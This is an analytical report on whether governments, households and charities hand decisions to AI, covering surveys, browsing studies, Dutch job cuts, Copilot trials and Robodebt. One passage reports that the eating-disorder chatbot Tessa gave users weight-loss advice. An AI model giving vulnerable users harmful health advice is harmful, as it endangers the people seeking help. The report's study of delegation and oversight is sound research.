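The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* concluded in 2025 that government AI use "trails the private sector". It drew on 200 examples from eleven areas of government and attributed the lag to skills shortages, outdated systems, difficulties in sharing data and pilot projects that never grew. This is compatible with Gallup's results because the OECD examined projects that governments run, which do not include a teacher's use of a personal ChatGPT account.

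The Hoover Institution also found that government lags behind the private sector, with 25% of its respondents using generative AI compared with two-thirds of private-sector workers. That comparison probably exaggerates the lag, because almost two years after the private-sector figure, Gallup found only 41% of private-sector employees using AI of any kind. The two-thirds figure must come from a very different sample or question.

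Governments' use of AI looks much more advanced when surveys count agencies instead of people, because an agency can count as a user even if only one of its teams has a chatbot. According to IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work*, 87% of 175 Australian government agencies use AI, but only 8% use it to create the labels that make records searchable. In New Zealand, the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* recorded 545 uses at 59 organisations, twice as many as in the previous survey, but only 167 were in operation.

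Governments also tend to keep official AI projects out of their most consequential work. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) found that 31 of 36 member countries use AI in internal processes and 27 in public services, but only 13 in policymaking. Governments that use generative AI mostly use it to help officials draft, search and summarise. The data mostly describe 2023 and 2024 and leave out the United States and Germany, so they may understate how much governments use AI now.

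### What worker-led use means for shelter

The shelter hypothesis concerns pressure on organisations, but workers can start using AI even when their employer is under no pressure. A teacher may open ChatGPT because it is cheap and they would like to finish a task sooner. Leibenstein's argument that people without competitors make their working lives easier predicts this quite well. In the Turing Institute survey, about 80% of generative AI users said it made them more productive, and 67% said it freed time for more creative or enjoyable work.

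Shelter from the market may delay an agency's purchase of AI more than it delays staff from using AI on their own initiative. An agency has to get a new system through procurement, security checks and perhaps a union, while an official only has to open a browser. But senior staff do not necessarily oppose AI. The Fabian Society published a survey of 2,067 members of the FDA, a union for managers and professionals in the British civil service. The union's general secretary said the survey showed a strong appetite for AI, and complained that departments were introducing it inconsistently.

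If pressure from competitive sectors were already reaching public employees, many of them would probably report rising demands. In the Turing Institute survey, 29% of generative AI users said that AI had increased what was expected of them. The share was more than half in South Africa but below 20% in Britain, the EU and the United States. South Africans, who made up less than a third of the users, accounted for more than half of those who reported higher expectations. The low shares in the other three regions are evidence that users there use AI by choice, but this evidence is indirect because the question was about the effects of AI and not about why people had started using it.

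Pressure could still come later. Expectations had risen most in South Africa and among technology staff, the groups whose organisations had most often adopted AI. The South African respondents were also younger and more likely to be supervisors, so this pattern doesn't prove that official adoption makes employers more demanding. But it could, because once an employer pays for a tool that saves each official an hour a day, someone will probably ask how the officials use that time.

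Worker-led use is also hard for an organisation to control. Only 8% of the British respondents had heard of the government's framework for generative AI, which was more than a year old. In the Hoover Institution's survey, 51% didn't know whether their organisation had a policy on generative AI. A ministry could therefore decide to keep people in charge of benefit claims while some of its officers paste the claims into a chatbot and ask what to do.

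The people with the most authority to refuse AI are also the most likely to use it. Esnaashari and colleagues found that 84% of supervisors had used some form of AI, compared with 68% of other staff. Gallup found a similar pattern in the US workforce as a whole, with 69% of leaders and 40% of employees without management duties using it. Leaders do more desk work, which explains part of the difference. A director who drafts every memo with AI may still find it hard to tell caseworkers not to use it.

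### How to ask about delegation

Fortune reports that Hatzidakis also uses AI to help write student references, because it is hard to keep finding new ways to call a child creative. In this case, the teacher has already judged the student and the software only supplies the wording. If the software had read the student's work and chosen which strengths to praise, the teacher would have delegated the judgement. Gallup's survey would record the same answer in both cases.

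Most survey questions ask about tasks, which makes it hard to tell how much people delegate to AI. Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that in the second quarter of 2026, 51% of AI users in the US workforce used it for writing and editing, 49% for search or research and 16% for automation. Automation may involve little delegation, such as copying figures between spreadsheets, while writing may involve more, as when an official asks for a draft refusal letter and also accepts the reasons in it.

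The British civil service asks its staff how much time AI tools have saved them. An officer who approves two hundred AI recommendations without reading them would report a large saving, and so would one who uses AI to write up long meetings. The Center for Data Innovation's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index* (2026), a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, measures enthusiasm, confidence, access to tools, training and how far AI has become part of everyday work. These measures would help a government that wants more AI use, but they don't show whether staff or AI make the decisions.

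Esnaashari and colleagues asked a more relevant question, about whether people had used decision-support AI, such as systems that sort patients by urgency. Between 25% and 32% of respondents in Britain, the EU and the United States said they had, as did 62% in South Africa. The paper's definition mentions only medical decisions, but 47% of people in economic and financial management also said yes, so it's unclear what they had in mind. The answers also don't show whether respondents followed the system's advice.

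In Gallup's November 2026 results, most of the frequent AI users report no change in the mental effort their work takes (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). This is weak evidence that they have not handed over their hardest decisions, since many would presumably find work less demanding if they had. But deciding may be only a small part of their jobs, and people may not notice that they have stopped weighing a case for themselves.

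To measure delegation, researchers would have to ask about particular decisions. For example, they could ask benefit officers: "Think of the last twenty claims in which software suggested an outcome. In how many did you reach your own view before you saw the suggestion, and in how many did you decide differently from it?" They could also ask how long officers spent on each claim and whether they needed a manager's permission to disagree. An officer who rarely forms an independent view, spends two minutes on each file and has to justify every disagreement has delegated most of the decisions to the software.

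The number of disagreements is hard to interpret without knowing how often the software is wrong. Suppose officers overrule 2% of its suggestions, and independent reviewers find errors in 8% of a sample. Even if every overruling was correct, the officers let through three-quarters of the errors. If the reviewers had found errors in only 2%, the same officers might have been checking carefully.

People may not admit to approving files unread, so researchers should check survey answers against the office's records where they can. To test whether shelter protects human decisions, they would need to ask claims handlers at private insurers the same questions. If the benefit officers overruled more of the software's mistakes than the insurers' staff did, that would be better evidence of protection than any difference in how often the two groups use AI.

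## What browsing and survey data show about AI in households

Public employees who use a chatbot on their own initiative still have a manager and a workload. Households have neither, and no competitor will replace a household that compares broadband deals by hand. If people also delegate work and decisions to AI at home, competition can't be the only cause.

### Browsing records from home computers

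*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses records from Comscore, a company that measures website audiences. Comscore rewards volunteers for installing software that logs every site they open. The records cover more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024.

By the end of 2024, 16.3% of households had opened ChatGPT on a home computer, up from 9.3% a year earlier. The share was 24% where the head of the household was under 35 and 11% in the oldest group. It was 20% among high-income households and 13% among low-income ones. ChatGPT took up only 0.4% of all browsing time.

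AI seems to have spread at least as fast at home as at work. Blank and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 33.7% of Americans had used generative AI outside work, while 26.4% of employed people had used it in their jobs. In Stanford University's *Younger, wealthier households are pulling ahead on AI's benefits*, Blank suggests this is because a person at home only has to type a request, whereas a workplace may need whole teams to agree on a chatbot.

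To find out what people used ChatGPT for, the researchers looked at the other sites people opened in the same half-hour. They had used an AI model to sort 160,000 sites by purpose. "Productive" sites were for tasks such as schoolwork, job hunting, shopping and paying bills, while leisure sites included Facebook and Twitch. Productive sites took up 80% of browsing time around ChatGPT visits, compared with about 55% for similar households that never used it, which suggests that people turned to ChatGPT mostly for chores.

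### The instrument and its weak point

Comparing ChatGPT users with non-users could mislead, because the same event can change both ChatGPT use and browsing. Someone who loses a job, for example, may write cover letters with ChatGPT and also spend more time on job sites. Blank and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a factor that makes a household more likely to adopt ChatGPT but should not otherwise affect how its browsing changes.

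The instrument was each household's exposure to ChatGPT, measured as the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites whose main activities ChatGPT could later do, such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so households could not have chosen these sites with it in mind. By the end of 2024, 20% of the most exposed third of households had tried ChatGPT, compared with 12% of the least exposed third.

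The researchers then compared browsing in 2022 and 2024 across 42,886 households, matching them by age, income and region. In the table, 1.0 means adopting ChatGPT made no difference to browsing time. The last column gives the 95% confidence range calculated from the study's t-statistics.

| Browsing time | Simple comparison | With the instrument | Range with the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 1.7 times | 3.5 times | 1.3 to 9.5 |
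| Leisure sites | 1.5 times | 4.5 times | 1.1 to 18.5 |
| Productive sites | 1.7 times | 1.0 times | 0.4 to 2.8 |

The main finding is that ChatGPT increased leisure browsing and left productive browsing unchanged. This result depends on the instrument, because in the simple comparison without it, productive time rose more than leisure time. The estimate for productive browsing is also imprecise, ranging from a fall of more than half to a near tripling. The estimates for shares of browsing are more precise. Leisure's share rose by 31 percentage points, and the productive share fell by 21.

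The weak point is the assumption that browsing habits in 2021 affected later changes only through ChatGPT. For each unit of exposure (on a logarithmic scale), adoption was 1.9 percentage points higher and leisure browsing grew by about 2.9% more. The method attributes all of that extra growth to the few additional households that adopted ChatGPT, which turns a small difference into an estimated 4.5-fold increase. If exposure raised leisure browsing by 1% in some other way, the estimated increase among adopters would be about 70% even if ChatGPT had no effect.

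Leisure browsing could also have risen for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, a teenager who spent 2021 on study sites might leave school in 2023 and play games on the same computer. Blank and colleagues control for the broad types of site each household used. They also find that exposed households' browsing was not already diverging in the year before ChatGPT came out, and that most of the change came in 2024, when adoption surged. These checks make a hidden cause less likely, but a case like the teenager's could pass all of them. The method also implies that leisure browsing rose about 93-fold among low-income households. Even the low end of the confidence range, a sevenfold rise, is hard to believe.

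### From browsing time to efficiency

Blank and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT made people 76% to 176% more efficient at digital chores. They could not see how many bills people paid or trips they booked, so they inferred the gain from how people spent their time.

The estimate starts from rainy weather, which keeps people indoors and online. For each 1% that rain added to total browsing, leisure browsing rose by 1.37% and productive browsing by 0.93%, about two-thirds as much. After households adopted ChatGPT, leisure browsing rose by 151 log points (100 log points means multiplying by about 2.7). At the rainy-day ratio, productive browsing should have risen by about 102 points, but it rose by only 1. In the model, the 101-point shortfall reflects people finishing chores faster, which gives the 176%.

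That figure assumes that ChatGPT did not improve leisure. If it did, that improvement would explain some of the extra leisure browsing, and the estimated gain would be smaller. Across all the assumptions the researchers tried, the estimate ranges from 1% to 176%.

These percentages understate the gain in speed, because the model can estimate it only after scaling it down by a factor that reflects how quickly extra chores lose their value. Undoing the scaling at the researchers' preferred setting gives a speed gain of about 32-fold to 500-fold. Nobody gets through all their online chores 500 times faster, though ChatGPT may well diagnose a leaking tap in two minutes instead of thirty. The study is reasonable evidence that people save time on chores, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

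The records also leave out phone use and everything people do offline. A parent who asks ChatGPT on a phone whether a child's fever needs a doctor does not appear in them. The records don't include the conversations either, so they don't show whether someone asked ChatGPT for a list of flights or let it pick one. They show that households took up AI without pressure from competitors, but not that households delegated decisions to it.

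### Advice and companionship

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

The 68% figure comes closest to measuring delegation, but it includes people who ignored the advice. Someone who asks a chatbot, a sister and a friend whether to drop a course still has to choose among three opinions.

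About 93% of these young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, so few seem to have replaced all their friends with AI. In most countries, those with AI companions were more likely to rate the relationship as medium than as high or low. They also reported more loneliness, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI made them lonelier, or something else explained both.

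Australia's online safety regulator surveyed 1,950 people aged 10 to 17 in early 2026. Leaver (2026), in *Who's Raising Our Children—Parents or AI?*, reports that 54% of them used AI for personal or social reasons, and a third of that group had asked it what to do in a particular situation. Most of those who discussed personal problems with AI had first used it for something else, such as homework or entertainment. A family that welcomes a chatbot for homework may therefore not notice when a child starts asking it for personal advice.

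Adults use AI this way less often. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI as a secret confidant*, cites Pew Research Center polling showing that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for company. Among people under 30, 20% use them for support or advice. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who seek such support than think chatbots help.

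The reasons teenagers give for using AI companions have little to do with competition. Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* lists entertainment (30%), curiosity (28%), advice (18%), constant availability (17%) and freedom from judgement (14%). Only 9% said AI was easier to talk to than real people. In an 11-country survey by the youth organisation Young Life, most respondents with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). The two results are compatible, because people can find software easier to confide in without that being why they started using it.

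### Parents and children

Parents seem more reluctant to delegate decisions about their children. *Mental health chatbots for kids?* (Powell, 2026) describes a survey in which 76% were less than comfortable with mental health chatbots for children, despite a shortage of therapists. Holquist (2026) found in *Parents Trust School Communications About Education Far More Than AI, Social Media* that parents trust their child's school far more than AI for information about the child's education. This fits the earlier argument that shelter best protects a decision when the person making it wants to keep doing so.

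But these are attitudes, and a tired parent may act differently. Children also use AI without their parents knowing. In France, 40% of children aged 11 and 12 use general-purpose AI tools such as ChatGPT every week, while only 26% of their parents realise it, according to The News International's *French parents underestimate children’s AI use, survey finds* (2026). In many of these families, the child alone decided to take advice from AI.

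### Whether pressure reaches the home

Households don't compete in a market, but people in them compete for things like university places and jobs. As in Meng's model, other people's use of AI gives them a reason to use it too.

Browsing and survey data provide indirect evidence that competition leads people to use AI for school and job applications. Blank and colleagues found that visits to certain sites were unusually common around ChatGPT visits, including the learning platforms Canvas and Blackboard, several textbook publishers, and the job sites Indeed and LinkedIn. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most children say they use chatbots for homework. These findings show that people use AI where they compete, but not that competition is the cause, since a pupil may use ChatGPT to keep up with classmates or just to finish an essay sooner.

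Comparing grading systems could help show whether pupils use AI because of pressure or convenience. Some teachers mark against a fixed standard, while others give top grades only to the best tenth of the class. If pupils used AI more under the second system, and more still once their classmates did, they would probably be responding to pressure. If use were the same under both, convenience would be the better explanation.

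Schools can also bring AI into the home by requiring or teaching it. *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (Holquist, 2026) found that parents expect schools to teach responsible use, although they worry about AI's effect on learning. Parents therefore support some of the schools' influence.

Sellers' pricing might push households to use AI. Suppose an airline uses software to estimate the most each customer will pay. A family with an AI assistant could check hundreds of fares and wait for a cheap one, while a family that searches by hand might pay £80 more for the same seats. Services could also start to assume that everyone has an assistant. A clinic might release appointments at random times during the night because most patients' software can book them, and a council might expect appeals as detailed as the ones AI writes.

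The browsing records can't test these two hypothesized routes because they include neither prices nor waiting times. A good test would send matched shoppers, with and without AI assistants, to the same sellers. If the shoppers without assistants paid more, that would show that refusing AI has a cost. If the difference grew as more customers got assistants, that would show that the cost depends on other people's choices. A household could still refuse AI and survive, but a poor one might not be able to afford the higher prices.

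### The case that nothing is lost

A household that chooses convenience may have lost nothing. A couple who let ChatGPT plan their holiday can spend the evening watching television instead of comparing hotels, and they can still do the planning themselves next year. Stigler replied to Leibenstein that people who take life easier are getting something they value. His argument is more persuasive here than in a tax office, because the couple bear most of the consequences of a bad choice. In Stanford University's *AI’s big productivity boost?*, Blank calls faster chores the "glass-half-full view". The less cheerful view is that people don't seem to spend the time they save on learning new skills, but preferring a film to a course doesn't mean they have lost control of their lives.

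This argument is convincing for holidays and shopping. But it assumes people can go back to deciding for themselves, which they might not be able to do if they lose the skill or the confidence. Researchers could test this by taking AI away from regular users for a month and comparing their decisions with those of similar people who had never relied on it. In a survey of nearly 3,000 teenagers in the US, Brazil and France, most said chatbots helped them understand material more deeply, but a substantial share felt less creative when using AI, according to Digital Wellness Lab's *Recommendations for Industry*.

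The argument also fails if the harm falls on someone else. A child who takes a chatbot's bad advice about an illness did not agree to the risk in the way an adult might. A teenager who stops calling a friend because AI is easier to talk to leaves that friend lonelier too. Researchers would have to follow both of them over time to find out whether this happens, since a single survey can't show whether the loneliness came first.

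Some of the harm from households' use of AI might fall on the public. Blank and colleagues estimate that adopting ChatGPT cut the share of browsing time that households spent on news sites by about 4 percentage points and raised the share spent on games by about 10. People may have got their news from ChatGPT instead. But if they ended up knowing less about what their government was doing, they would be less able to hold it to account, and no household would weigh that harm against the convenience of using ChatGPT.

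## Budget pressure and AI savings plans in governments and charities

Unlike a household, a government department doesn't set its own budget. Ministers and a parliament can cut it and leave the department's managers to find the savings. If AI looks like the easiest way to save money, managers may delegate to it even though they have no competitors. The Netherlands is a good place to study this because its government has published both the amounts to be saved and the dates it set them.

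### The Dutch plan

On 26 October 2026, the Dutch government announced that it would cut an estimated 25,000 full-time jobs from central government. The savings should start at €900 million in 2027 and reach €3.5 billion a year from 2035, according to *Netherlands to cut 25,000 government jobs as it turns to AI* (Stan, 2026). Ministries, inspectorates and the agencies that carry out policy will lose the most, and some departments could shrink by 45% or even 60%.

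Police, defence and the courts are exempt from the job cuts because Eric van der Burg, the state secretary in charge, considers safety the government's core task, according to EenVandaag's *Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren?* (2026). Darroch (2026) reports in *Van der Burg plans to use more AI so government can cut payroll* that the tax office and the employment benefits agency, UWV, will probably have to contribute to the savings, although both are already under strain.

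News reports put the cut at 15% or 16% of staff, depending on whether they use a baseline of 168,000 or 160,000 civil servants. The savings work out at €140,000 for each job cut, well above what a typical civil servant costs, so the government must be counting on savings elsewhere too. It plans to sell buildings, standardise IT systems and provide one desk for every two employees.

Van der Burg's main example is that AI could check tax returns, so that the tax office needs fewer people to do it. This is closer to delegation than drafting letters would be, because software that decides a return needs no human attention has in effect accepted the return.

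In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax office used a risk-scoring model to help choose which families to investigate and wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Frits van der Meer, an emeritus professor of public services, told EenVandaag that the state still needs staff to deal with the aftermath. He thinks Van der Burg overestimates AI, because much government work depends on direct contact with citizens and businesses.

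### Savings first, AI plan later

The government could have worked out which jobs AI can do and then entered the savings in its budget. It did the reverse.

In October 2025, the Dutch government (2025) was working towards a savings target that would rise to €1 billion a year in 2029. A new coalition of D66, VVD and CDA then kept this aim. *Aan de slag* (2026), their agreement of 30 January, promised a slim and effective state. The accompanying budget table set two savings targets for the civil service, reaching €0.4 billion and €1 billion a year in 2030.

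The coalition's leaders also sent the responsible ministers a letter, the Dutch government's *Opdrachtbrief Slagvaardige Overheid*, asking for a smaller civil service, a government-wide savings target, and the best possible use of technology to streamline the ministries.

Van der Burg set out the next steps in the Dutch government's *Actieagenda Slagvaardige Overheid* on 26 June 2026. The savings targets had been in place for almost five months, but the government still had to investigate how it could use AI for repetitive administrative work. Van der Burg also wanted to reduce overhead jobs, such as management and internal services, from 50% of posts in the core ministries to about 35%, with help from AI "where possible".

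In September the Dutch cabinet added €200 million a year in savings from simpler rules, starting in 2028, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet wil extra bezuinigen door regels te versimpelen* (2026). The October announcement gave the total of €3.5 billion and the number of jobs. In the accompanying letter to parliament, *Voortgangsbrief Slagvaardige Overheid* (2026), Van der Burg promised a long-term approach within six months. The cabinet will set its goals and savings plans for AI in the first quarter of 2027.

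Van der Meer objects to starting with a sum of money. He argues that it would be better to examine whom each department hired over the past six years, why, and what they achieved, and then debate which posts are worth keeping.

This sequence shows that the savings did not come from a finished AI plan, but it doesn't rule out that ministers considered AI when they chose the sum. Stan reports that Parliament has passed non-binding motions asking for a 20% rise in government productivity through AI. If each person did 20% more, the government could do the same work with 16.7% fewer people, which is close to the planned cut. Some politicians may therefore have had AI in mind all along, although the match could be a coincidence.

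AI is only one part of the plan, and most of the gain should come from simpler policies with fewer exceptions, according to Dagblad010's *Aantal rijksambtenaren moet komende jaren met 25.000 dalen* (2026). Van der Burg admits that efficiency can't cover all the cuts and that the government will have to scale back or stop some activities.

Simpler policies could still encourage delegation by making it easier to replace officials with software later. An official who applies a benefit rule with twelve exceptions has to judge which of them fits a family's circumstances. A rule with two exceptions is much easier for software to apply and leaves the family less to dispute.

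### Fewer checks on the same offices

The June agenda's proposed changes to oversight may matter as much for human control as its AI projects. Van der Burg wants to shrink the layers of internal control that check whether departments did what they planned, and accepts that this means taking more risks, including with the lawfulness of spending. He also wants to reconsider the roles of the data protection authority and the national audit office.

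The October plan goes further. It would sharply reduce the number of policy evaluations the government carries out, now roughly 400 a year, and tighten the freedom of information law that journalists and citizens use to obtain documents. Van der Burg argues that many requests are so broad that officials can't tell what people want.

Cutting pointless paperwork can give officials more time for cases. But audits and evaluations are also how a ministry would discover that caseworkers had stopped reading the files. If a department loses 45% of its staff, gains an AI system and has fewer outside checks, the remaining officials will find it easier to approve the system's recommendations unread, and other people will be less likely to notice.

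### Where the pressure began

Budget pressure counts as spillover only if it began in competitive sectors. In the Dutch case, most of it seems to have begun elsewhere. In its *Budgettaire tabel*, the coalition raises defence spending by €9.5 billion in 2030 and eventually by €19.3 billion a year, to meet the agreed NATO norm. The savings on the civil service equal less than a fifth of that final sum. The pressure comes partly from rivalry between states, the first incentive listed by Kulveit and colleagues. It also affects tax inspectors, whose work has nothing to do with defence.

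Politics also played a part. The number of central government officials grew by 41% between 2018 and 2025, and Van der Burg wrote in June that people had not seen better results. In the fiscal model of Bastani and colleagues, the main source of pressure is tax revenue lost to automation. The June agenda does not mention this loss, which may add pressure later but doesn't explain this plan.

The labour market links government more directly to private firms. In van Trigt's (2026) interview, *Staatssecretaris Eric van der Burg*, the state secretary said that the government is the biggest competitor of other organisations looking for staff. The government similarly argued, in an answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that less bureaucracy would leave more capacity for society's priorities. In Baumol's account, firms bid up the wages that public services have to pay, whereas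 Dutch ministers want to reduce public employment partly so that other employers can find people.

### Comparison with firms and other countries

Comparison with private companies is probably not driving the plan. The June agenda contains no figures on private companies' productivity and no consultant's estimate of what AI could do. Van der Burg wrote that the government "is not a company", though it still has to deliver. In their letter, the coalition leaders mention the private sector as a source of knowledge and Estonia as an example of good digital services.

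Governments more often compare themselves with other governments. Van der Burg credits a member of parliament's note, "Towards the best government in Europe", with useful ideas. This looks like the imitation that DiMaggio and Powell described, in which organisations without a clear measure of success copy ones that seem successful.

But an international comparison could equally support hiring more people. The Netherlands has 70.9 civil servants per thousand inhabitants, against an EU average of 94 and 147.2 in Denmark, and the June agenda acknowledges that the Dutch civil service is relatively small. The cabinet instead compared the service's current size with its size in 2018.

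The best-known estimate of what AI could do for governments comes from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister. In July 2024, it argued that AI could partly automate over 40% of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. Its researchers based these figures on a language model's assessment of which tasks AI could help with, which is weaker evidence than observing officials use AI. The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026) notes that critics objected to this use of AI.

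### Britain and France

In October 2026, the British Treasury announced £16 billion of efficiencies and savings. The announcement mentions AI in several places but gives no figure for how much it will save, according to The Straits Times. Without that figure, nobody will know how much AI contributed if departments reach the total. Departments that fall short could also turn to AI to make up the difference, however large.

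The Institute for Government's *John Healey needs a reality check on civil service cuts* argues that ambitious budget announcements need to be backed up. British officials have also had mixed instructions on AI. Until a minister intervened in October 2026, official guidance was to use it only when necessary, to limit its environmental impact. In February 2025, almost 10% of English health trusts still had no electronic patient records, which an AI system would need to make much use of a patient's history.

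The Department for Business and Trade has gone further and tied a staff restructuring to AI. Civil Service World's *Technology cannot replace trust* (2026) criticises this "AI-enabled" restructure and argues that reformers should work with staff instead of making changes by stealth. The criticism concerns how managers treated employees, and is not evidence that software now makes the department's decisions.

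In June 2026, after a ten-month trial, the French government announced the rollout of an AI assistant to all its public employees, but said it would not accept AI that replaces civil servants or dehumanises their dealings with the public. All three governments want their officials to use AI, but only the Netherlands has combined this with a published target for job cuts on this scale, so access to the technology can't explain the difference.

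### What the trials measured

The Dutch cut would be less worrying for human control if AI assistants could save enough time to cover it. Fewer officials could then handle the routine writing, and officials would still make the decisions. Trials in Britain and France give some idea of how much time these assistants save.

In the largest British trial, the Government Digital Service gave about 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. The trial ran from October to December 2024. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial with 1,000 licences over the same months and published its evaluation in August 2025.

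| Trial | How researchers measured the effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 12 organisations | Users estimated the time they saved | 26 minutes a day on average |
| UK, Department for Business and Trade | Diaries, interviews and observed tasks | Faster summaries, but no firm evidence of higher productivity |
| France, before the national rollout | Time spent on particular tasks | About 12% less for writing and 16% less for summarising |

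The 26-minute figure is the weakest, although it comes from the largest trial, because users reported their own savings and there was no control group. People who enjoy a new tool may overestimate how much time it saves and forget the time they spend correcting its output.

The business department's evaluators checked more carefully, by observing staff on a small set of tasks. Copilot users wrote summaries faster and better than other staff, but they analysed data in Excel more slowly and with more mistakes. They produced presentations faster but to a lower standard. The department therefore found no good evidence that Copilot made staff more productive, about a year before it described its restructure as AI-enabled.

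A British civil servant works about 7.4 hours, or 444 minutes, a day. Saving 26 minutes frees just under 6% of that time. For 15% fewer people to do the same work, each official would have to save about 67 minutes a day.

The French figures give a similar result. An official who spends two hours a day writing and one hour summarising would save about 24 minutes. Someone who wrote all day would save 12%, still less than the Dutch cut. Summarising all day would save just enough to cover the cut, but few officials do that.

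These calculations probably underestimate the savings available in 2027. The British trials used the AI of late 2024, and current systems can carry out long tasks that those assistants could only help with. But much of the improvement comes from systems that do the whole task, and using such a system for a task that includes a judgement means delegating the judgement.

That leaves the Dutch government with a gap between what AI has saved as an aid to staff and what the budget requires. The government says it will fill the gap by stopping some work, simplifying rules and selling buildings. It could also let AI handle whole cases, and managers will come under more pressure to do so if the other measures disappoint.

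None of the three trials recorded how often officials accepted the assistant's reasoning along with its wording, so they can't show whether delegation had begun. The figures also don't show how officials used the time they saved. An official who saved 26 minutes might have read more files, answered more emails or gone home earlier, and only some of those uses would let a ministry employ fewer people.

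### Robodebt

Expected savings led the Australian government to automate decisions, without AI, in a scheme that has since ended and that Australians came to call Robodebt. In 2015, the department that ran Centrelink, the national benefits office, proposed a new way to find people who had been overpaid. The federal budget that May counted on the scheme to save well over A$1 billion.

Centrelink has no competitors. Before it automated its reviews, its officers checked suspicious cases by hand, often asking employers for payslips, and completed about 20,000 reviews a year. The automated scheme raised this to as many as 20,000 a week. It compared the income people had reported to Centrelink with their annual income in tax records. If the two differed and the person could not explain why, the software spread the annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt.

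Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the second half. The software would average the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights and count A$1,000 as income in each fortnight on benefits. The person would be asked to repay money, although every payment had been correct, and would then have to find payslips, sometimes from several years earlier, to disprove the debt.

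Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, but the scheme went ahead. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was not valid. It stopped relying on averaging alone and announced in 2020 that it would refund A$721 million.

The government then settled a class action by agreeing to pay a further A$112 million in compensation. Including refunds and cancelled debts, the settlement was worth about A$1.8 billion and covered more than 400,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, concluded in July 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million, and the scheme cost more overall than it saved.

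Centrelink had no competitors to which people on benefits could take their claims, so it could continue the faulty scheme for more than three years until a court case stopped it. The savings were also in the budget from the start, so any minister who abandoned the scheme would have had to find the money elsewhere.

Robodebt is a single case, so it can't show how often savings targets end this way, and ministers also wanted to look tough on welfare fraud. Its software was far cruder than current AI, which could read payslips and notice that someone had worked for only half the year. But the decisive step was removing the officers who used to check the evidence before claiming a debt. Most of the savings came from that step, so they would have depended on it even with better software.

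### Lost grants and charities

Charities also depend on funding from donors and governments, so cuts could push them towards AI in the same way. There is little evidence that this is happening.

Many charities have recently had their funding disrupted, and many have adopted AI. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, found that about a third of US nonprofits had some disruption to their government funding in early 2025, such as a lost or delayed grant. In Britain, the Charity Digital Skills Report found that 76% of charities were using AI in 2025, up from 61% a year before. These surveys cover different countries, and neither connects the two trends. Charity staff could have started using ChatGPT because it made their work easier, as teachers and civil servants did.

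Few cases are documented well enough to show why a charity delegated work to AI. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States decided to close its telephone and online helpline and direct people to other resources, including a chatbot called Tessa. It took Tessa offline within days of the news, after users reported that the chatbot had given them weight-loss advice. The association cited growing demand and legal risks as reasons for closing the helpline. Helpline staff had just voted to form a union and believed the vote was the real reason, and neither side blamed a funder.

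The American grant cuts of 2025 could help show whether budget pressure leads charities to delegate work to AI, because they hit some charities and spared similar ones, often for political reasons unrelated to how the charities worked. If counselling charities that lost a grant later let chatbots answer more of their callers than those that kept their funding, that would be good evidence of this effect. Funders could also apply pressure without cutting grants, by asking applicants how they use AI, but applicants may just add a paragraph about AI to their forms without changing how they work.

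### Whether governments can refuse

Budgets are political choices, so a government can decide not to pass this pressure on. In the Dutch budget table, for example, the coalition's new levy on citizens, the "freedom contribution", brings in €3.4 billion a year to help pay for defence. The savings on the civil service are worth €3.5 billion, so a levy twice as large would have paid for almost all of the 25,000 jobs.

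*Analyse Coalitieakkoord 2026-2030* (2026), by the official research institutes CPB and PBL, finds that the coalition also raises taxes on income and labour and cuts spending on care and social security. The cabinet therefore weighed several ways to find money. It exempted the courts, the police and defence from cuts, so ministers can protect work they consider too important to cut. They could also protect the officers who decide benefit claims.

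Governments also often fail to make the cuts they announce. EenVandaag reports that every Dutch cabinet since Ruud Lubbers took office in 1982 has wanted a smaller civil service. Yet the number of central government officials rose from about 139,000 in 2021 to 168,000 in 2025. Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, told The Straits Times that governments had followed earlier cuts with more hiring, and that AI could create work as well as remove it. Officials who have seen several such targets come and go may reasonably wait for this one to pass, as Kornai's account of soft budgets would predict.

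The freedom to refuse belongs mainly to the cabinet and parliament, though. The director of a benefits agency can't introduce a levy, so once the finance ministry has cut the agency's budget by the expected savings, the director has to cut services, lengthen queues or let software decide more claims. Using software will often cause the fewest complaints in the first year. A government's budget decision can therefore push its agencies to delegate to AI much as competition pushes companies.

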